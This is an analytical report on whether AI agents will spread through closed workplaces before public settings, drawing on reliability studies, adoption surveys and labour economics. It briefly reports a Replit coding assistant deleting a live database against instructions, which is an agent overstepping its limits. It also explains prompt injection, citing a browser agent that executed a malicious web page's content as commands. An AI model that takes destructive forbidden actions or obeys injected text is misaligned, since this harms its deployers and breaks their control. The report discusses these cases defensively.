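# Will capable AI agents spread through closed workplaces before open public settings?

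## What counts as an agent, a closed setting and being first

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a web browser, a company database or a program that sends email. Agents write and repair software, handle refund requests, sort documents and buy things online. Companies run them on their own systems, and individuals run them on phones and laptops.

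Many people expect AI agents to follow the path usually attributed to driverless vehicles, which worked in mines and ports before they drove on city streets. Agents would then become common first in workplaces that one organisation controls, and only later in places open to anyone. People disagree about this, partly over the facts and partly because they mean different things by "agent", "closed" and "first". The same figures can support opposite answers depending on the meaning.

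### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

A chatbot on an online shoe shop's website can tell a customer that she has thirty days to return a pair, and she then fills in the form herself. A fixed automation in the same shop might issue a return label whenever a form arrives with a valid number for an order less than thirty days old. It follows a rule a programmer wrote, so nothing happens if the customer mistypes the number. An agent is told to settle the customer's return, and nobody specifies the steps in advance. It reads her email, finds the order under her old address, works out which of two parcels she means, issues the label and writes back to her.

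Developers define agents in much the same way. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word for systems in which the language model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots and programs that only label a text as positive or negative. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps its state from one interaction to the next, plans in several steps, calls outside tools and can act without a person's approval at every step. Chatbots lack the tools and the lasting state, and traditional automation has no language model.

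The borders are untidy all the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes that no agreed definition exists, and in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) its researchers count any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of thirty prominent products, set a higher bar. An agent must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, must be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and must cope with vague orders. (They add that verbs like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation, with no claim about intentions. That is the right way to read them throughout.)

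Whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counts as an agent on its default settings depends on the definition. Those settings require the user to approve each action, so a strict reading of *ASTELD* excludes it, while Anthropic's reading includes it. Anthropic's reading seems better, because the model still works out the steps and the user only approves them.

A single product can also be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT can answer a question about train fares and, in its agent mode, operate the railway's website. So the number of ChatGPT users is a poor guide to how many people use agents.

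### Autonomy and deployers

Autonomy is how long and how far an agent acts before a person must approve or correct it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and where it works. They grade it by the user's role. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver signs off, and an observer watches. One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run all day unsupervised in the background. An agent with dozens of tools may stop for feedback every few minutes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, uses the same distinction, in which the tools determine what an agent can act on and the configuration determines how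 independently it acts.

Users change the configuration as they gain experience, some by removing approval steps, the points at which an agent must wait for a person to agree to its next action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so some were still watching the agent's work.

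The deployer is the organisation or person who puts an agent to work, as distinct from the developer who made the model. The European Union's AI Act uses the same word in Article 3, but excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. This report includes those users, because a comparison between workplaces and the public has to count households. A woman who tells an agent to tidy her photo folder is as much a deployer as an insurer that uses a thousand agents to process claims.

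### Closed and open settings

A closed setting is one where a single organisation controls who and what the agent interacts with, which tools it has and how people undo its errors. In a home, one person can have this control. In an open setting, the agent interacts with people, websites or other agents that its deployer does not control.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an open environment more narrowly, for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. Such an environment has no central governing body, so the parties cannot assume shared rules and start from distrust. The wider definition suits this question better, because a human stranger or a web page can also mislead an agent.

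Four questions place an agent on one side or the other:

- Who controls the environment?
- Who can put text or people in front of the agent?
- Who bears the cost of a mistake?
- Can anyone undo it?

It matters who wrote the text an agent reads, because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text and does not reliably tell them apart. Someone can therefore plant a sentence in a web page or document that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, could execute the content of a malicious web page as commands. An agent that reads only what its deployer's own staff have written is much harder to attack this way.

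The question of who pays for errors matters because a deployer that pays for every error has a strong reason to prevent them, and that reason weakens when a customer pays. Recital 13 of the AI Act notes that the use of an AI system may affect people other than the deployer.

The distinction between closed and open settings does not always match the one between companies and consumers, as four ordinary cases show.

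| Agent | Who controls the environment | Who can put text in front of it | Who bears a mistake | Can anyone undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a company's private repository | The company | Its own staff | The company | Usually, by restoring an earlier version |
| Company's agent that answers customers | The company | Anyone who writes in | The customer, the company or both | Often not, once a message has gone out |
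| Personal agent that sorts its owner's files | The owner | Mostly the owner | The owner | Usually, from a backup |
| Personal agent that shops on the web | Many shops and websites | Any seller or author of a page | The owner, sometimes the seller | Only on the seller's refund terms |

The customer-service agent works in an open setting because anyone can write to it, even though it belongs to a company and runs on the company's systems. Article 3 of the AI Act makes a comparable distinction for physical places. A "publicly accessible space" may be privately owned as long as an undetermined number of people can enter it, so a shopping centre qualifies. By analogy, the chat window on an airline's website is an open setting.

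The file-sorting agent is a consumer product in a closed setting, because the owner of the files decides what it can reach. According to *How are AI agents used?*, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the login details or gives a code tool the access keys. The setting is not perfectly closed, since a downloads folder is full of files that strangers wrote.

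Outside text can enter workplaces in the same way. A coding agent stays in a closed setting as long as it reads only the company's own code. Once someone lets it look up documentation on the web or pull in outside software, it also reads text from strangers. On six of the thirteen enterprise platforms for building agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, an agent can start work on a trigger, such as a new email or a change in a database, and carry on with no human involved. A database change normally comes from inside the firm, but an email can come from anyone, so two agents that a firm builds on the same platform may work in quite different settings.

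The setting also does not determine how autonomous an agent is. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses set up from templates, act mostly on internal databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues place them at the highest level of autonomy when they run on automatic triggers, although by default they require approval. Comet, which works on the open web, ranks at the top two levels. ChatGPT Agent also works on the open web but needs its user's approval before a checkout.

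Reversibility is the hardest of the four tests to measure. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in its data as irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. Claude did the classifying, and the sample was about a million single tool calls, nearly half of them in software engineering. Each call is counted separately, so a coding job with three hundred small edits counts three hundred times as much as a service agent that sends one wrong email. The share of agents that can do something irreversible is probably a good deal higher than the share of actions.

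### Three meanings of "first"

"First" can refer to first real use, when an agent does a job that somebody depends on, as opposed to a demonstration or a trial. It can also refer to wide use, measured by how many firms or people use agents at all, or to deep use, where deployers hand over a large share of their work and give the agent high autonomy in doing it.

An invented example shows how first real use, wide use and deep use can give different answers. In March a haulage firm lets an agent correct its warehouse records, with a supervisor approving each correction. In June a phone maker adds a shopping agent to its phones. By Christmas two million people use it, and a typical user gives it one purchase in twenty and approves each one. The next spring the haulage firm stops requiring approval for small corrections, and the agent now makes nine in ten of them. The closed workplace came first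 on first real use, by three months, and the public setting came first on wide use. The workplace also came first on deep use, because its agent does 90% of the work, mostly without approval, compared with 5% for the shopping agent. If a hobbyist had let an agent sell his old bicycle on a public marketplace in February, the public setting would have come first on first real use, but the other two answers would be the same.

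Gaps this large appear in real data. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures cover all generative AI and predate most of today's agents, so they don't measure current agent use, but they show that a technology can be widely used yet take up little of people's working time. A similar gap appears within a single product. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median, about 45 seconds, did not show the growth in the longest runs. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

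The way researchers collect evidence can also skew the answer. Staufer and colleagues list only publicly available products, which is reasonable for a catalogue but leaves out, for example, an agent that a bank has built for its own staff. Their release dates are evidence of when products went on sale, but not of whether companies were using agents privately before then. Survey percentages can also be hard to compare, because a survey of firms counts a company with 50,000 employees once, while a survey of adults would count each of those employees.

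Three views of the likely order compete, and their holders do not always have the same meaning of "first" in mind.

Those who expect closed workplaces to come first argue that agents will do serious work inside organisations before they do it in public, because an organisation can choose what an agent encounters and fix its mistakes. A central premise is the "capability-reliability gap", Narayanan and Kapoor's term in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably enough when mistakes have serious consequences.

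Some argue that agents will spread among the public first, or at the same time as in workplaces, because individuals can start using an agent in minutes while a firm has to deal with old systems, security rules and legal risk. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this argument about language models in general in *Power to the people* (2025). He thought they had reversed the usual order, in which a new technology spreads from governments to corporations and then to ordinary people.

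On one view, the task determines where agents spread first. Agents are adopted first for work where someone can easily check the result and correct errors, no matter who delegates it or where it happens. Software is the obvious example, because programmers can test code and restore an old version at a company or at home. It made up nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic counted.

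## The case that closed workplaces come first

Few of the people whose arguments support this view state it outright. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, sort uses of AI by how serious an error would be, regardless of who controls the setting. Karpathy compares agents with self-driving cars but does not say that companies will use them before the public does, and in *Power to the people* he argued the reverse for language models in general. Together, though, their premises support the view. If an agent's mistakes are frequent and serious, the deployers who can safely give it a lot of work are those who can limit what it encounters, find its mistakes and undo them. Those are mostly organisations running agents on their own systems. The claim is about where agents are given a lot of work, so millions of people trying out a shopping agent would not refute it.

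### From demonstration to product

Narayanan and Kapoor start with how AI systems improve through practice. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their software by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how fast they could expand each round. Agents that book travel or serve customers fall in between. Their mistakes are much less serious than a crash, but still too serious for an agent to learn simply by making them.

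A company can avoid part of that cost by letting an agent practise on a copy of its own database, where a wrong refund moves no money. Nobody has an equally accurate copy of the public web.

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, came to a similar position from experience. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he described a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in 2013. Nobody had to intervene, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, engineers were still working on it, and people in remote centres were still helping the cars. He therefore objected to calling 2025 the year of agents and proposed "the decade of agents" instead.

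Karpathy gave his reasons that October in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work again. By his rough count, his five years at Tesla covered two or three nines.

Karpathy's ten-year estimate already looks too long for programming. Two months after the interview, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news article about his estimate that only 5,000 people have access to the strongest AI systems. By March 2026 he had largely stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic.

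That estimate was about speed. If progress is fast, closed workplaces could still come first, but with a shorter lead, perhaps months instead of years.

### Errors over many steps

The usual argument for why long tasks are hard is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
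|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | under 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five tasks that take 50 steps. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets it work about ten times as long at the same overall success rate, so the nines Karpathy describes matter much more for long tasks than for short ones.

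The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it counts every mistake as final, when agents can retry a failed step, run a test or go back. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine in ten of them. It then succeeds on 99.9% of steps, and completes a 50-step task 95% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested something similar in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by making tools fail on purpose with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well as they did without the faults.

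An agent's errors are not independent from step to step. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks of 50 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong, for about 50 errors in all. If the errors are scattered at random, about 61 tasks will have none. If they all fall in ten unusually hard tasks, 90 will have none. A deployer who can identify the ten hard tasks in advance can give them to a person and the rest to the agent.

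Agents do complete some long runs. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, examined a Google demonstration in which a team of agents wrote an operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. They criticised the "single prompt" claim, since the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Yet they accepted that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which would be practically impossible if each step had an independent 99% chance of success. Google had also built software to stop and restart stuck agents, so some of the recovery came from the environment around the model.

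The arithmetic also makes agents look better than they are because it leaves out one kind of failure. An agent that misreads an instruction at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still complete the wrong task, which leaves no faulty step to retry. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when someone rephrased the instructions, even though they coped with broken tools.

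### What the reliability tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

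Rabanser and colleagues used two tests. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, using a fixed set of tools and rules to change bookings and issue refunds. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's tighter structure makes consistent behaviour easier, but allow that the difficulty of the tests or how they ran them may also have contributed.

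After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was in its result. On τ-bench, recent models were better than older ones at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had got right. On GAIA, most were no better, and some of the newest were worse. So on open-ended work it is harder to pick out the failures that need a person's attention.

This is probably the best experimental support for the closed-first view, but the support is only partial. Narrow conditions seem to help, and an organisation can narrow an agent's conditions by fixing its tools, data formats and the wording of its instructions. But τ-bench tests customer service, which is an open setting because anyone can write in, and its customers are simulated. Closed workplaces also aren't always narrower than public settings, since an airline can limit a public chat agent to a short list of actions, while a company can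 have an internal agent work through ten years of badly labelled files.

Closed work can be messy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI inside their own companies. Based on benchmark scores, the best models at the start of September 2026 were estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the task length for the same success rate in OpenAI's internal data, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. If Naam is right, an organisation has to choose suitable tasks and check the results, as well as control the setting.

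### Checking, logging and undoing

A person who approves every action can catch many errors, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is rarely worth it. It uses up most of the time the agent saves. Reviewers then start approving without looking, or a competitor with fewer checks wins the business. They prefer controls from computer security and safety engineering:

- Least privilege, which gives an agent access only to what its task requires.
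- Monitoring, so that a person steps in when behaviour departs from what they expected.
- Circuit breakers, which stop the agent automatically once it crosses a set limit.
- Reversible actions, so that someone can restore the earlier state.

Almost all of these safeguards depend on owning the systems the agent uses. An insurer can let an agent read claims but not pay them, log every change, stop it after twenty unusual changes in an hour and restore last night's records. A traveller whose agent books flights on an airline's website can do little more than set a spending limit. She cannot see the airline's logs or reverse the transaction if the agent books the wrong flight.

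The advantage depends on the controls that the organisation sets up. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which an assistant made by Replit, a coding company, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A closed setting lets an organisation keep a separate backup or remove the assistant's permission to delete data, but someone has to set up these safeguards.

Human review can also make up for an agent's unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

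### Who pays and who gains

A company that uses an agent on its own accounts keeps the savings and pays for the mistakes, so it can compare the two and has good reason to stop if the mistakes cost more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to push companies towards careful control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth the money. They accept that this fails when a company can make others bear the consequences of poor safety, as American meatpackers and mine owners once did.

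A reader commenting on Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* similarly suggests that a start-up has better odds building a coding agent than one that books plane tickets, because the coding agent promises savings to the executives who buy it, while the booking agent mainly benefits consumers and junior staff. This is one person's guess, but a plausible one.

However, the same incentive can also lead a company to deploy agents to the public early. A company that replaces its support staff with an agent saves their wages, while customers bear much of the harm from wrong answers. The closed-first view therefore holds only if customers, courts or regulators make the company bear the consequences of those errors. Otherwise, the company has reason to be careful with agents in its accounts department but not with those that answer customers.

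### The objection that agents have no bodies

One objection to comparing AI agents with self-driving cars is that software cannot run people over. If a shopping agent orders the wrong shoes, its owner can return them and try again. Patel raised a similar objection with Karpathy, and added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

Karpathy agreed that work involving only information is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and he expected faster adoption as a result. He also accepted that many jobs lack the severe consequences of failure that slowed self-driving. But he argued that software is not generally safe, because one flaw in production code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. He reasoned that a coding agent produces output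 constantly, so at a similar rate of errors per unit of work its first serious mistake would come much sooner.

Karpathy also expected agents to run into the legal, insurance and social problems that driverless cars have had. His example was people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars to stop them, and he expected an equivalent for agents. Such interference is a problem of open settings, since few outsiders can reach an agent inside a company's accounts.

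These replies work for banking, security and production software, where a single error that passes every check can cost more than the agent has ever saved. They are much weaker for mistakes like ordering the wrong shoes. Where mistakes do little harm, the view gives no strong reason to expect public adoption to come later, and its defenders should concede those cases.

### What to expect if the view is right

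The evidence that bears on the view is how much work deployers hand over, and how often an agent acts without approval, in jobs where an error costs real money:

1. Companies will stop approving individual actions by agents on internal records before they do so for agents that deal with customers. The view would be in trouble if most companies automated refunds to strangers first.
2. Shopping and booking agents will keep an approval step before payment after most experienced users of coding agents have dropped theirs. If the leading consumer products start paying without asking, and people leave that setting on, the view is wrong about purchases.
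3. Within a single company, agents will move from copies of the data to live internal systems and then to the public. Companies that start in public and bring the agent inside later would count against the view.
4. Open settings will catch up once reliability on open-ended tasks improves. If it improves and agents still stay inside companies, something other than reliability was holding them back.

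How long the lead lasts depends on how fast agents improve. In February 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated in *New Paper*, a post about an early version of their reliability study, that a straight-line projection of their results would bring agents to 100% reliability in early 2029, three years later. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine of reliability to be as hard as the one before. They think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they did not think current agents were on course to reach that. If the straight-line projection is right, closed workplaces may have only a few years' lead, and predictions 1 and 2 will have to come true before 2029.

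## The case that the public comes first, or at the same time

The closed-first view depends on how much harm an agent's mistakes do. People who expect the public to adopt agents before companies, or at the same time, look instead at what it takes to start using them, as Karpathy did for language models in general. Their case is strongest as a claim that many people will use agents, since people can do that without handing over much work.

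### The cost of starting

Another copy of a model costs far less than another car, as Patel told Karpathy. A developer with one working shopping agent can offer it to ten million people by updating an app they already have. Each task still uses computing power, so the agent isn't free to run.

A company also pays fixed costs for integration, data, training and reorganisation before it hands an agent the first task. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 connecting an agent to its invoicing system, reviewing its security and training staff, and then saves $2 per invoice. It breaks even after 30,000 invoices. A man who spends fifteen minutes giving an agent access to his email, and saves ten minutes on each parcel he returns, breaks even on the second parcel, so he starts sooner, though the firm may gain far more in the end.

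Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, put the same idea into a simple model. A worker uses generative AI for a task when the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adoption. That cost has three parts: barriers that everyone doing the task faces, such as rules on confidential data; the worker's own reluctance or inexperience; and a remainder particular to that worker and task. The same tool can therefore spread quickly in one place and slowly in another.

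Their survey data fit this. Based on how useful generative AI should be in their jobs, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants were predicted to use it, but only 16.8% do, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same economists. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use it, about twice the predicted share. The economists suspect that privacy rules hold the secretaries back and that teachers have more say over how they work. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the public-first view, since people have more say over their own errands than over almost any job.

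The last premise is that an agent's errors for one person, such as buying the wrong shoes, are small and often refundable. If a retailer's agent misprices the same shoes, every customer sees the wrong price until someone notices. The premise fails for bank transfers and for emails that can't be unsent. A flaw in a popular personal agent also repeats across all its users, so if a million people each lose $20, the total loss is $20 million. But each person considers their own $20 when deciding whether to use the agent, so the total does little to slow adoption until a regulator or newspaper adds it up.

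### The chatbot precedent

Chatbots are the main evidence that low starting costs matter this much. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) ran the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. They added questions to an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that is modelled on the government's monthly labour survey, and weighted the answers to match the population. They also copied the government's 1984 questions about computers to compare the two technologies at the same age.

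*Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) found in its first full survey wave, in August 2024, that 28% of employed people used generative AI for their job and 32.7% of all adults used it outside work. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. The two technologies had spread at a similar pace at work, but counting home use as well, generative AI had reached nearly twice as many people. The paper suggests that cost may explain this, since a computer was expensive and ChatGPT was free.

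They have since repeated the survey every quarter and publish the results as three series: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Overall*.

| Wave | Outside work (% of all adults) | For work (% of employed adults) | Either (% of all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 44.6 |
| August 2025 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
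| February 2026 | 51.3 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| May 2026 | 54.8 | 45.2 | 61.8 |

(The current series puts the August 2024 wave several points above the figures first published, so the older numbers should not be set beside the 2026 ones.)

In every wave, the share of adults using generative AI outside work has been higher than the share of workers using it at work. The gap grew from under three points to just over eleven in a year, and has since narrowed to just under ten. But the first share is of all adults in this age group, and only about 74% of them had jobs in late 2024, so the 45% of workers who use it at work are roughly a third of all adults. Since 61.8% of adults use generative AI for something and 54.8% use it outside work, only 7% use it for work alone. Roughly four in five of those who use it at work therefore also use it outside work, which fits "at the same time" better than "first".

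Other surveys mostly agree that personal use is ahead of work use. Researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in December 2025 and found that, among those familiar with generative AI, more than half used it personally and 35% used it at work. Personal use was more common even among full-time employees. But a March 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that half of the employed Americans who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. This may be because people who use AI at work use it more.

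The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and Deming. It used a language model to sort messages from consumer accounts into work and non-work. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. Deming wrote in his newsletter, forklightning, that work messages grew 3.4 times in the year from June 2024 and non-work messages 8 times, which raised the non-work share from about half to 73%. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from people who already had accounts, so new users with different interests explain less than a third of it. The model had no information about users' jobs, so it could have classified an accountant's question about tax as either work or non-work.

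OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the work share of consumer requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The new series starts from a different level, so it does not continue the 2025 one.

I would be easy to read too much into that fall.

 

According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the data cover only accounts that individuals manage, and leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. So when an employer buys its own accounts or a programmer moves to an agent, that work drops out of the data and the public's share rises. The survey figures are better evidence for the public-first view because the survey questions cover all of a person's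 use.

### How tools enter firms through employees

Some of the AI use that surveys count as work use began at home. Bick and colleagues (2024) quote Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, on an earlier case. In the early 2010s, employees who disliked their company's document software signed up for Box in a web browser and started using it with their teams. Levie said this mostly happened outside the IT department's control for perhaps the first couple of years, and he saw the same pattern in generative AI. He is recalling his own company's success, but he had little reason to invent the part about IT departments.

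OpenAI similarly says in *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) that employees and small teams brought in ChatGPT and showed that it was useful before companies organised the buying. The guide ends with an offer to help businesses adopt OpenAI's products, so it is partly a sales document. The gap between worker and firm adoption gives some independent support. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, against about 41% of workers in November.

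That gap doesn't measure unapproved use, because a manager may know that staff use a chatbot and still answer that the firm has not adopted AI. In the *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* by CCIA, a technology trade association, workers said their employers were twice as likely to support generative AI as to oppose it. Many employees were probably using AI before their employer formally adopted it, without breaking any rule.

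Influence also runs from work to home. Comparing home use between people who do and don't use the technology at work would mislead, because enthusiasts use it everywhere. In their 2026 paper, Bick and colleagues instead predicted each person's use at work from how many other people doing the same tasks used it. People whose tasks led them to use it at work were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The method assumes that enthusiasts within a broad occupation don't gravitate to particular tasks. They didn't run the same test for the effect of home use on work use, so the claim that consumers taught companies to use chatbots rests mostly on testimony.

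An employee can bring in an agent the same way, but with larger consequences. Pasting a paragraph into a chatbot exposes that paragraph, while letting a personal agent operate a browser logged in to the company's sales system gives it whatever access the employee has. Companies have more reason to block personal agents than they had to block chatbots, and many can.

### What the sellers want

Companies that build personal agents are betting that as many people will hand over errands to them as took up chatbots. OpenAI is in the strongest position to make that bet because it can offer agents to its existing ChatGPT users. Its paper *From asking to doing* (2026) put their number at more than a billion.

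OpenAI gains from individuals in two other ways, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Enthusiasts who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their companies to buy the more expensive enterprise version. Personal use also suits advertising, which OpenAI was testing in February 2026, while Anthropic had promised to stay free of ads. Axios adds that enterprise subscriptions are key to long-term revenue growth, so OpenAI is not relying on individuals alone. A company with these interests will tend to describe consumer demand generously, so its forecasts deserve less weight than its usage counts.

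### Talking and acting

One objection is that talking to a chatbot is different from letting a system act. A bad answer does nothing until someone follows it, whereas an agent with a payment card can spend money. OpenAI's own figures support the objection. Chatterji and colleagues separated requests for information or advice ("asking") from requests for an output such as text or code ("doing"). According to Deming, asking made up 52% of messages by July 2025, and the share for doing had fallen since a year earlier, when the two were level. *From asking to doing* has a headline about action, but the evidence for it comes from work, where people were more than twice as likely to ask for an output as they were outside work. Even "doing" here mostly means writing something that a person then uses.

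Supporters of the public-first view can reply that people mostly talked to ChatGPT because talking was most of what it could do. Once an agent appears inside the same app, its users have already learned how to give instructions. There is some evidence that use widens with experience. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, though the second figure is a running total that can only rise. Bick and colleagues found a smaller effect at work, where people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more of their tasks. The average worker does 4.7 tasks.

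An approval step addresses another part of the objection. A shopper who confirms each purchase doesn't need to trust the agent much, and she can catch its mistakes with a few seconds of reading. That is enough for wide use, but not for deep use, where she would stop checking. The spread of chatbots is weak evidence about when people will stop checking, because people didn't have to give a chatbot their password or card.

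### What supporters should expect

If starting costs decide the order, surveys that ask the same people the same question about agents should find one adult in five using them outside work before one worker in five uses them on the job. A lead of two or three percentage points would fit the "same time" version. A ten-point lead for workers would be evidence against both versions.

On this view, the self-employed and the smallest firms would take up agents before large companies, because they have no procurement process and few old systems. Those who stress control over the setting would expect large organisations to go first, because they have logs and backups, so the order of adoption is a useful test. Inside large companies, employees would use agents on their personal accounts before the company signs a contract.

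The two views disagree most directly about shopping. Supporters of the closed-first view expect that people will keep having to approve an agent's purchases before it pays. Supporters of the public-first view should expect people to let an agent spend small, refundable sums without asking, perhaps up to the price of a takeaway, before most companies let one pay invoices unsupervised.

People who expect agents to reach the public first, or at the same time, should also expect people outside work to shift from asking for advice to handing over tasks. If people at home still mostly ask for advice at the end of 2027, while people at work hand over whole tasks, the spread of chatbots will have been a poor guide to the spread of agents.

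## The case that the task decides, not the setting

The third view is that an agent spreads in any setting once it does a task more cheaply than a person, after counting the cost of checks and mistakes. For example, an agent that tidies records may do so for an insurer or for a retired man with a box of scanned letters, and the same condition applies to both. The idea comes from labour economics and is older than language models.

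### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Task-based economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine or a person does each one more cheaply. An accounts clerk, for example, enters invoices and argues with suppliers about damaged goods. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as entering invoices, but make people more useful in tasks that need problem-solving or complex communication, such as arguing with suppliers.

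The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have written a series of papers since 2018 about this division of tasks between people and machines. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they described how automation reduces employment by displacing people from tasks they used to do, while new tasks in which people have the advantage increase it. Checking an agent's work is probably a new task of this kind, and its cost matters a great deal.

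Language models have widened the range of tasks a machine can attempt, because nobody has to write the rules down first. An agent can read a supplier's email about damaged goods and draft a reply. But a firm will still hand a task over only if the machine can do it and costs less than the person.

### Why possible automation often did not pay

The second condition is much harder to meet than the first. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, measured the difference for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They searched a US government database of occupations and picked out 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting goods for defects. They surveyed people who knew each job about how accurate the work had to be. Then they estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost to build, maintain and run over five years, and compared this with the wages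 of the people doing the task.

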